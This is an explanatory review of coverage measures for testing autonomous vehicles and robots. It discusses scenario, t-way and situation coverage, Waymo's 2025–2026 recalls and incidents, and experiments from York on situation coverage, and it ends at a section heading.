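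A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the courier approaches". A *logical scenario* turns the description into quantities with ranges, such as a courier speed of 10 to 50 km/h, a walking speed of 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second, and a pedestrian who steps out 5 to 45 metres ahead. A *concrete scenario* gives each quantity one value, such as 30 km/h, 1.5 metres per second and 20 metres. A simulator or test track can only run concrete scenarios.

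A team that has run at least one concrete version of 18 of its 20 functional scenarios can report 90% coverage. That figure shows little about how much of each parameter's range the tests covered, so testers often divide each range into intervals, called bins, and count how many the tests have reached. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this method and reports that, after more than 1,000 runs, its tests had reached all 8 bins for approach angle and all 9 for initial distance.

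Nine runs would be enough to produce those two percentages, if each used a different distance and together they included all eight angles. Those runs would cover only 9 of the 72 combinations of angle and distance. The study ran far more tests than that, and its overall index also gives weight to combinations of parameters, but neither affects the two separate percentages.

*WM-Cov* counts pairs for this reason, arguing that driving failures often arise from interactions between the context and the vehicle's behaviour. It sorts simulated runs along six dimensions, including the operating conditions, the type of interaction and the kind of failure. Its overall score is

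Cov = *α* × (weighted average coverage of single dimensions) + (1 − *α*) × (coverage of selected pairs),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. Suppose a set of tests reaches every bin in every dimension but only a quarter of the pairs. With *α* at 0.5 the score is 62.5%, and with *α* at 0.9 it is 92.5%. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how many pairs remain untested.

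The width of the bins also matters. With three quantities and ten bins each, the pedestrian scenario has 1,000 combinations, and halving the width of every bin raises this to 8,000. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that finer steps mean more tests, while coarser steps cover less of the range. Wide bins also rely more on the uniformity hypothesis. If one bin runs from 5 to 15 metres, a test in which the courier stops for a pedestrian who steps out at 14 metres also counts as coverage for one who steps out at 6. *A Graph-based Framework* cites earlier work which found that the usual ways of choosing parameter values offer no systematic method for deciding what coverage is meaningful.

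Other tools measure which situations a fleet has already met on the road. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 short scenes from vehicles operated by Nuro, a self-driving company. Their checklist came from a large study of human drivers that classified 95 kinds of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. They trained a large image-and-text AI model to label the scenes, then trained a smaller model to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's software had already computed. The smaller model takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

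A company can use such a tool to see which conflicts its vehicles have rarely met, but the labels are imperfect. Averaged over the categories, the smaller model missed about a fifth of the conflicts present, and nearly a fifth of the conflicts it reported were wrong. A wrong report could cause a conflict to be counted as covered when the fleet had never encountered it.

The experiment also used only 68 of the 95 conflicts, leaving out the group in which a single vehicle runs off the road. That group includes loss of traction, so none of the 68 would have matched the courier's slide across the snow.

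### What a fixed script leaves out

Alexander and colleagues note that an individual scenario test is adequate once it has run to completion. Suppose a script makes a simulated pedestrian step out after four seconds. With last month's software, the courier reached her at that moment and had to brake hard. A new version drives more cautiously, so she has crossed before the courier arrives. The scenario still runs to its end and counts as covered, although the courier never had to react.

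A real pedestrian would also respond to what the courier does. If she can walk on, stop or turn back at each of five moments, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences for her alone, and a script covers one of them. Alexander and colleagues argue that much of the behaviour worth testing begins once the robot has left the expected course and must improvise, at which point a script is no longer useful.

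Testers can instead give the pedestrian rules for reacting to the vehicle. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) placed up to five simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road. Some acted at random. Others started to cross when the vehicle came within a set distance, so a slower vehicle would still meet them. The most complex type planned a route that stayed close to the vehicle. Penalties for time spent on the road and for changing direction discouraged wildly unrealistic movements.

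In tests on one simple road, Franco-Vivo found that scenario coverage added no information beyond situation coverage. He was also assessing the pedestrians, not the vehicle. A test ended once a pedestrian had stepped into the vehicle's path while a collision was still avoidable, and the result did not depend on whether the vehicle avoided it.

### Covering combinations of factors

Reactive pedestrians make each run more demanding, but testers still have to choose the conditions in which to run it. Suppose the courier team lists ten factors that may each be present or absent. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. The team could instead test every *pair* of values, such as rain with darkness, or rain without darkness. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, so there are 180 pairs of values, which six runs are enough to cover.

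| Run | Rain | Darkness | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Parked van | Worn tyres | Roadworks | Weak signal | Heavy load | Steep hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
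| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Run 1 covers the case where both factors are absent, for every pair. Each factor appears in three of the other five runs, so any two factors appear together in at least one run. No two factors appear in the same three runs, so each also appears at least once without the other.

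*T-way coverage* extends this to groups of any size *t*. It is the fraction of all value combinations for *t* factors that appear in at least one test. The six runs cover every two-way combination but only 660 of the 960 three-way combinations, or about 69%. For example, no run combines rain, worn tyres and a steep hill, so the tests will miss a fault that makes the courier's brakes fail only when all three are present. Twelve well-chosen runs, still far fewer than 1,024, can cover every three-way combination.

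NIST (2022), the US standards agency, recommends measuring coverage of this kind for autonomous systems. It argues that these systems must work in an enormous range of environments, with different lighting, weather, animals and road markings, and that existing statistical and structural measures are badly inadequate for many of the resulting problems. NIST is therefore developing tools that measure how much of the space of possible inputs a set of tests covers. Testing only small combinations of factors, such as pairs, is safe only if few dangerous failures depend on larger combinations.

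Snow is not among the ten factors. The team could run all 1,024 combinations and reach 100% coverage for every value of *t* without ever testing the courier on snow. Adding snow as an eleventh factor would raise the number of pairs of values from 180 to 220. The tests already run would cover 200 of them, or 91%, and the missing 20 would be snow paired with the presence or absence of each of the other ten factors.

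## What robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026 show about untested circumstances

Driverless taxis have met awkward circumstances on real roads, not just in invented examples like the courier on the snowy verge. The best-documented cases come from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, and say how it will fix the defect. This report starts a recall, but Waymo seldom has to bring its cars in, because the fix is usually new software or a new limit on where they may drive.

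| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for a flooded lane without stopping |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a freeway construction zone at speed |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off although an officer had signalled them to stop |

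The counts are high because the cars share their software, so a recall covers every car that runs the faulty version, including those that never malfunctioned. The table does not include the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, which Waymo described in a blog post and in answers to a California regulator.

### A blackout that overloaded the remote staff

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. A car may also ask a remote human agent to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

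Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, the agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

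The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. Some had other causes, such as congestion, so the figure overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the other cars, and in two instances police, fire or other emergency staff moved a car.

That day the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, so one car tested at one dark signal would probably have passed. The trouble came from the combined load the cars put on the remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, they keep up. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, even though each car still behaves as designed. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the staff.

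In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described the road conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that accounts for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He argued that this is difficult if a company treats each car as independent of the rest.

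Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This second change removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark signals without human help.

A fleet can also stop because of a fault in the company's own systems. In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stationary in traffic in Wuhan, China (The Next Web, 2026).

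### School buses and a fix that did not end the violations

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars had software for this, but they also had features that kept them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in, Waymo explained how the two conflicted.

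A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm, the hinged sign that tells traffic to wait. Waymo found it through its own monitoring of cars in service. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed new software that no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for the bus.

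This case is best described as an untried combination. Neither the stopped bus nor the need to make way for buses was new, and the features for making way had not caused such behaviour before August. A team that tested stopping for a school bus in July could have correctly marked that case as covered, but the result would no longer have applied in September. The length of the test also matters, because a car with the faulty release would still pass if the script ended as soon as the car stopped.

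The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Another, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

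In this incident the car correctly stayed stopped until a remote agent gave it wrong information. Tests that cover only the driving software and assume every remote answer is right could not reveal this weakness. To find it, testers would have to include the agents, the pictures on their screens and the mistakes they are likely to make.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion,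 so the later incidents may come from the original fault, remote staff or something else.

### Deep water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

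Someone had clearly anticipated flood water, since the software could detect it. Waymo said the defect applied only to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the combination of deep water and a fast road was untested, though the company did not explain why road speed mattered. The uniformity hypothesis may also have failed here. A tester who had seen a car deal safely with a flooded street at 25 mph might have marked "flood water" as covered and assumed that the result would hold at 40 mph.

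On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but left fixing their response to water for later. The limit helps only if Waymo knows in advance where the water will be. In a May 2026 letter, NHTSA still required an amended report describing the final remedy.

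### Closed lanes that kept changing form

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

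Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority among freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more if a car entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong adds, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures. Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered construction zones on 9 November, and the company added further restrictions over the next two days.

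A day after those three incidents, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic in what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead clears for an accident crew or a clean-up. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the officers blocked that way too.

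California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo soon halted freeway trips nationwide. The company says none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy.

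Designers of driving software would have anticipated roadworks, so their tests probably missed particular kinds of roadworks. A sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a parked patrol car can all close a lane, but each looks different to the sensors. If a test set has only one entry for "closed freeway lane", a single successful test with cones could count as full coverage. In the May events, the cars may also have faced an untested combination of hazards, driving into the roadworks to avoid something else.

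Of these events, the traffic break comes closest to an unlisted factor, though nobody outside Waymo knows whether its testers had listed it. It was also an emergent interaction, because the car moved to get around the police and the police moved to stop it.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of recall 26E087, describes a collision on 8 May 2026. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it halted at the stop line. Cross-traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo's software could recognise an officer's signal to stop, but it did not keep following the instruction after losing sight of the officer.

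Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Austin that very probably concerns the same collision, although the published version hides the exact day. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and a police officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Both vehicles were towed, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo recorded that its car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the company intends it to drive.

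This case is an emergent interaction because the danger depended on the order of events. One officer held the Waymo car back, an officer sent another driver across, and the Waymo car then entered the space, which the other driver had good reason to expect would stay empty. A test would have revealed the fault only if, after the car had stopped, the test hid the officer and then cleared the road before the officer gave a new signal.

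Waymo began distributing a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the update was meant to improve the response to manual commands from police and other emergency staff. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo identified no other collision caused by this fault.

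### Why the cases do not prove a coverage failure

Waymo does not publish its internal test sets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap in coverage caused any of these failures. For the flooded road, the recall report is consistent with three explanations. Waymo may never have tested deep water on a fast road. It may have tested this in a simulator whose water did not behave like real water. Or the test may have revealed the problem, and somebody judged it too rare to delay the service. Only the first would be a gap in coverage.

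The accounts also come largely from Waymo, which has commercial and legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Smith argues that the company should say specifically what happened, why, what it still does not know, and when it has made each promised change. Recall dates can also mislead, because a recall may come long after the fault and even after the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, including nine between February and December 2024. The whole fleet had software that made such collisions much less likely by 26 December 2024, but Waymo did not decide on the recall until May 2025.

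Most of these hazards were foreseeable. A careful list of what a city car might meet would include power cuts, school buses, floods, roadworks and traffic police. The designers seem to have missed the form that the hazard took, such as a queue of requests or an officer who disappears behind a lorry. The cases are therefore better evidence of untried combinations, emergent interactions and shared loads than of things that nobody had thought to list. This classification also benefits from hindsight, because the decisive combination is much easier to name once a car has met it.

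Recall reports also cover only failures. Waymo's cars have presumably handled many situations that its testers never planned for, but no public document gives a count of them.

### What crash rates say about rare circumstances

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes alongside the November recalls. The comparison depends on which crashes count as serious and whether the human drivers used similar roads. Even if the figure is accurate, it is consistent with everything described above.

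A crash rate is an average over all the miles a fleet drives, and very few of those miles involve unusual circumstances. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed freeway lane, and the cars crash 100 times as often per mile there as elsewhere, the overall crash rate rises by only about 0.1%. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn did not raise it at all because none ended in a collision, but construction workers were at risk each time a car entered their zone at speed.

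Waymo told Axios it believed that, after the November 2025 update, its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard there. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. But a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, can recur wherever the fleet operates.

Even for a single crash, how a robotaxi compares with a human driver depends on when the comparison starts. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026) gives Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before the impact. Waymo says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher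 speed. NTSB reports that the child had minor injuries. According to The Next Web, NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, a crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles. A careful driver might already have been travelling more slowly, which a comparison that starts when the child comes into view leaves out.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how other companies' cars perform. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. The agency referred to the cars' "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability", according to The Next Web.

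## Situation coverage: how it works and what experiments found

Situation coverage is the fraction of situations in a defined space that testers have run the robot in. These can be external, such as rain or people in the way, or internal, such as a sticky wheel or a weak link to the supervisor. Alexander and colleagues, who proposed the measure, warned against relying on any single kind of coverage.

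A situation is a starting state plus rules for how it may develop. Unlike a scripted scenario, it has no fixed sequence of events. For example, a situation might start with a cyclist at a side road and include rules for how she decides when to pull out.

### Building a grid of situations

Testers first choose *axes*, the ways in which situations can differ. For the courier, these may be the surface, the weather and the kind of road user it meets. They divide each axis into a few values, and each combination of one value per axis, such as grass, snow and a group of pedestrians, is a *cell*. A program then generates situations, a simulator runs them, and the program records which cells the runs reached. With four surfaces, four kinds of weather and five kinds of road user, there are 80 cells. If the runs reach 20 of them, situation coverage is 25%. When there are too many cells to cover, testers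 can aim to cover every pair of values from different axes instead, as in pairwise testing.

Testers use broad safety requirements, such as never hitting a person at speed, to decide whether the courier passed. They can therefore discover that the detailed requirements are wrong, for example when the courier brakes on time but slides across snow into someone. Alexander and colleagues suspected that this would be the main advantage of situation coverage over requirements-based testing.

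Later work at York calls the whole grid a *situation hyperspace*, since it usually has more than three axes. In the University of York blog post *Situation hyperspace* (2020), the researcher Zaid Tahir describes designing it as one of the hardest parts of the method. The grid has to contain realistic situations, and a program must be able to navigate it and build those situations in a simulator. Tahir suggested that the public could eventually be told a vehicle's situation coverage and pass rate.

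### Fifteen junctions and four kinds of road user

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated driverless car. Each junction may or may not have a road leading north, east, south or west, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Leaving out the one with no roads gives 15 junction shapes: four dead ends, two straight roads, four bends, four T-junctions and one crossroads.

The second axis is the kind of road user that the car meets, which can be a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Testers could treat the two axes separately and require each junction shape and each kind of road user to appear at least once. This gives 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If each run takes the car through one junction and past one road user, 15 runs can cover all 19.

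The stricter rule requires every kind of road user at every junction shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. The 15 runs that completed the shorter list would cover only 15 of these, or 25%.

Both lists leave out much detail. The simulator can draw roads at any angle, but the grid assigns each road to the nearest of four directions and treats two roads with the same direction as one. For real use, Alexander and colleagues would want at least eight directions, and possibly 16, to capture the sharp hairpins of country lanes. Eight directions give 255 shapes and 1,020 combined boxes, while 16 give 65,535 shapes and 262,140 boxes. Separating expert, poor and drunk drivers would add more boxes.

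### When a cell counts as covered

Suppose a simulated town has a crossroads, and a lorry drives around at the other end of town. A *macro* measure is based on what the situation as a whole contains, here both a crossroads and a lorry. A *micro* measure is based on small-scale events during the run, such as the courier following the lorry, overtaking it or meeting it at the crossroads.

Testers can also judge coverage either *ahead of the run* or *in the run*. Ahead of the run, they have only the starting state to go by, so they may tick the lorry-and-crossroads box even if the courier never meets the lorry. In the run, they tick it only once the courier interacts with a lorry at a crossroads. Alexander and colleagues suggest counting an interaction when the robot has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course to prevent a collision. They expect a program that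 detects this to be difficult to write.

Testers can sometimes predict what will happen from the starting state. If a parked car blocks the lane on the courier's route, the courier will very probably have to overtake it. More complex events are harder to arrange, because testers control only how a run begins. They may have to generate many situations and see which ones produce the event they want.

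It is also unclear when a single test of a situation is good enough. Unlike a scenario or requirements test, it has no natural end point, so a program could fill the grid with easy tests, such as ones where a lorry waits at every crossroads while the courier drives past. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend extra criteria for judging individual tests, and suggest that testers might fill each box ten times with different random details.

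### Sixty ticks and a missed lorry

Suppose the courier's software does not allow for the length of other vehicles. The courier approaches a crossroads from the east and turns right, towards the north. A lorry coming from the north is turning left, into the road the courier is leaving. The courier turns at the same time, as it might if the lorry were a car. But the lorry takes longer to clear the junction and its rear swings out further, so the two may collide.

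A test set can tick all 60 boxes without exposing this fault, because the boxes do not record which way anyone is going. At a crossroads, each vehicle can enter by any of four roads and leave by any of the other three, which gives 12 routes per vehicle and 144 pairs of routes. In some pairs the vehicles stay apart, but many pairs would tick the box, such as those where the lorry drives straight across in front of the courier. Only four pairs have the courier turning right into the road from which the lorry is turning left.

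If all 144 pairs were equally likely, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of including one of those four. Even a run that included one could miss the fault, which might appear only at certain speeds or with certain timing. Testers could add the direction of travel as an axis, but this box would then become 144. If they keep one box, they are assuming that the courier will either succeed on all of these routes or fail on all of them, which is called the uniformity hypothesis.

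Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that the grid at least forces testers to run cases with some of the properties needed to reveal the fault, since the courier must meet a lorry at a crossroads. They say that a useful measure should, at a minimum, lead testers to faults that other methods would find at about the same cost, and ideally also to faults that other methods would probably miss. A measure that fails the minimum is worse than the alternatives, which include using no coverage criterion at all.

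### A simulated car and 216 cells

Hawkins and Alexander compared situation coverage with random testing in 2019. Earlier researchers had proposed coverage criteria for robot situations but had not measured how well the resulting tests found faults. Hawkins and Alexander built a simple simulated town with straight roads, T-junctions, dead ends, and parked and moving cars. A driverless car had to find a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason.

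The grid's three axes were the distances from the car's start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each axis had six levels, giving 216 cells. A program generated random maps and ran only those that would fill an empty cell. It considered 20,000 maps in each of five repetitions and filled about 170 cells, or 80%.

For comparison, a random tester had the same computing time and ran every map it generated, an average of 218. These maps filled about 78 cells, or 36%. Both methods ran each map seven times, each time with a different seeded fault, such as a halved range for detecting road markings.

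| Result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 80% | 36% |
| Different faults found across all maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The coverage-guided tester more than doubled the coverage of the random tester, but both found every fault. Its maps each revealed slightly more faults on average (5.05, compared with 4.50). However, the random tester ran more maps in the same time (218, compared with 170), so it detected faults about 980 times in total, compared with about 860 times for the coverage-guided tester.

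The largest differences were for two overtaking faults, each of which coverage-guided runs found more often than random runs, by 16 percentage points. For the other five faults, the difference was 3 to 6 points. Hawkins and Alexander note that a car has more chances to overtake on a longer journey, and the coverage-guided maps had longer journeys because one axis required them. Making the random journeys longer might therefore have given much of the same benefit.

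A further experiment varied the number of candidate maps from 200 to 2,500, which gave coverage between 38% and 68%. Coverage was a poor predictor of the share of runs that found a fault, accounting for only about 17% of the variation in that share (*r*² = 0.17).

### Balancing situations in a driving simulator

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic camera images. In each run of their SitCov framework, a driverless car met one other vehicle at a T-junction. The two could collide on 12 combinations of routes. The framework also varied eight conditions, including rain, fog and road friction, and divided each into six levels.

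A full grid would have 12 × 6⁸ cells, or about 20 million, but the researchers ran 100 tests per experiment. SitCov therefore balanced each axis separately. For example, it counted how often it had used each level of rain and made less-used levels more likely to be chosen next. It did the same for the route combinations, but did not track which ones it had tested in heavy rain.

The car used a neural network to recognise the other vehicle in its camera images and braked if the vehicle appeared too close. Tahir and Alexander seeded three faults by changing the settings for this step. They counted every collision as a failure, including some that the car could not have avoided because the other vehicle suddenly turned into it.

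| Software under test | Failures in 100 random runs | Failures in 100 SitCov runs |
|---|---|---|
| No seeded fault | 30 | 30 |
| Recognises a vehicle only when almost certain | 69 | 58 |
| Ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Brakes only when the other vehicle is extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more failures with every seeded fault. Tahir and Alexander described the two methods as roughly equal, which is reasonable for so few runs. Even the largest gap, 69 against 58, is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

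There was also no clear reason to expect SitCov to produce more collisions than random generation. If the random generator chose every value with equal probability, both methods would use each level of rain and each pair of routes equally often in the long run. SitCov's balancing removes accidental unevenness, but it does not favour difficult situations.

Tahir and Alexander saw the benefit of SitCov in its more even spread of runs across route combinations, which let developers compare the combinations with more confidence. Random testing tried some combinations so rarely that their failure rates were unreliable, and a few showed 100%. SitCov's advantage is real but small in an experiment of this size. With 100 runs and 12 combinations, each combination gets about eight runs. If three of the eight end in a collision, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

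The car failed more often as the level of rainwater on the road rose, which the researchers attributed to poorer camera images. Lower road friction made no clear difference. The researchers examined each condition separately and left interactions between conditions for future work, so they could not tell whether slippery roads were dangerous only on certain routes.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with milder faults, expecting situation coverage to do better when faults were harder to find. Their first fault, for instance, raised the certainty needed to recognise a vehicle from 0.70 to 0.80, whereas Tahir's had raised it to 0.95. Random testing again found more failures overall, although the two methods were comparable on the second fault. With the third fault, which delayed braking,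 SitCov recorded 27 failures, fewer than when the car had no seeded fault. Delayed braking is unlikely to make a car safer, so the difference probably reflects the car's other weaknesses and chance variation between runs.

### A drone in a mine

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) used situation coverage to test a drone that surveys an underground mine. Their simulator recreated a mine from laser scans. The drone took off in an open area, flew into a tunnel, turned a corner, passed close to a wall and returned.

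The grid had five axes with two values each, giving 32 cells. The axes were whether the mission required turning a corner, whether an obstacle was in the way, whether any point on the route lay near a wall, whether the mine was lit or completely dark, and whether a person was present. The program generated situations at random and recorded the cells they reached. It also checked whether the drone met two safety requirements, which were to avoid collisions and to slow down when it detected a person within a set distance.

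The researchers chose faults using guide-words from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method for identifying how a system might depart from its intended behaviour. For "late", they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For "unintended", they introduced a false collision report every 20 seconds, and the drone then hit a wall. For "more", they increased the distance at which the drone treated a target point as reached, and it went off course and collided.

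SCALOFT detected all three faults, but the researchers did not compare it with another way of choosing tests. Since the program chose situations at random, the result shows that the safety checks worked in this simulator but does not show that measuring coverage helped.

One test revealed a weakness that nobody had seeded. In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a while, turned a corner and then flew into a bar. Darkness was one of the values on the grid, so testers would have to try it to fill the grid, whether or not they expected it to cause problems.

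### Targeting the riskiest situations

York's newest experiment gives priority to risky situations. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026) proposes describing the mine with fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp boundaries with degrees. An ordinary grid might count a tunnel two metres wide as narrow and one slightly wider as medium, while fuzzy logic can treat a tunnel as mostly narrow and partly medium. Expert rules, such as "a very dark and narrow tunnel is dangerous", then give each situation a risk score.

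In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) tested this approach on five altered versions of the drone's flight software. The guided method ran only situations with a risk score above 0.7, while the random method drew from all situations. Each method had ten runs per version.

| Change to the software | Detected in random runs | Detected in high-risk runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
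| Threshold | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stored value | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Condition | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic and stored value | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All five | 24% | 96% |

This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the paper reports no runs of the unaltered software in the same high-risk situations. The drone in the SCALOFT experiment had already crashed in the dark without a seeded fault. If the unaltered drone also crashes in most dark, narrow tunnels, a 96% detection rate shows mainly that the situations were difficult. The random runs cannot rule this out, because most took place in easier conditions.

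The experiment also tested something other than coverage, because the guided method concentrates on one part of the space and deliberately leaves the rest alone. It would therefore miss a fault that appears only in wide, well-lit tunnels. Alexander and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2015, arguing that testers do not always know which situations are difficult, and that if they did, they would already know roughly where most of the faults were. SASSI, another York method, searches for safety problems in factory robots. Proma and Alexander criticized it on similar grounds, arguing that a search guided by failures shows little about how thorough the testing was.

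### Why coverage did not beat random testing

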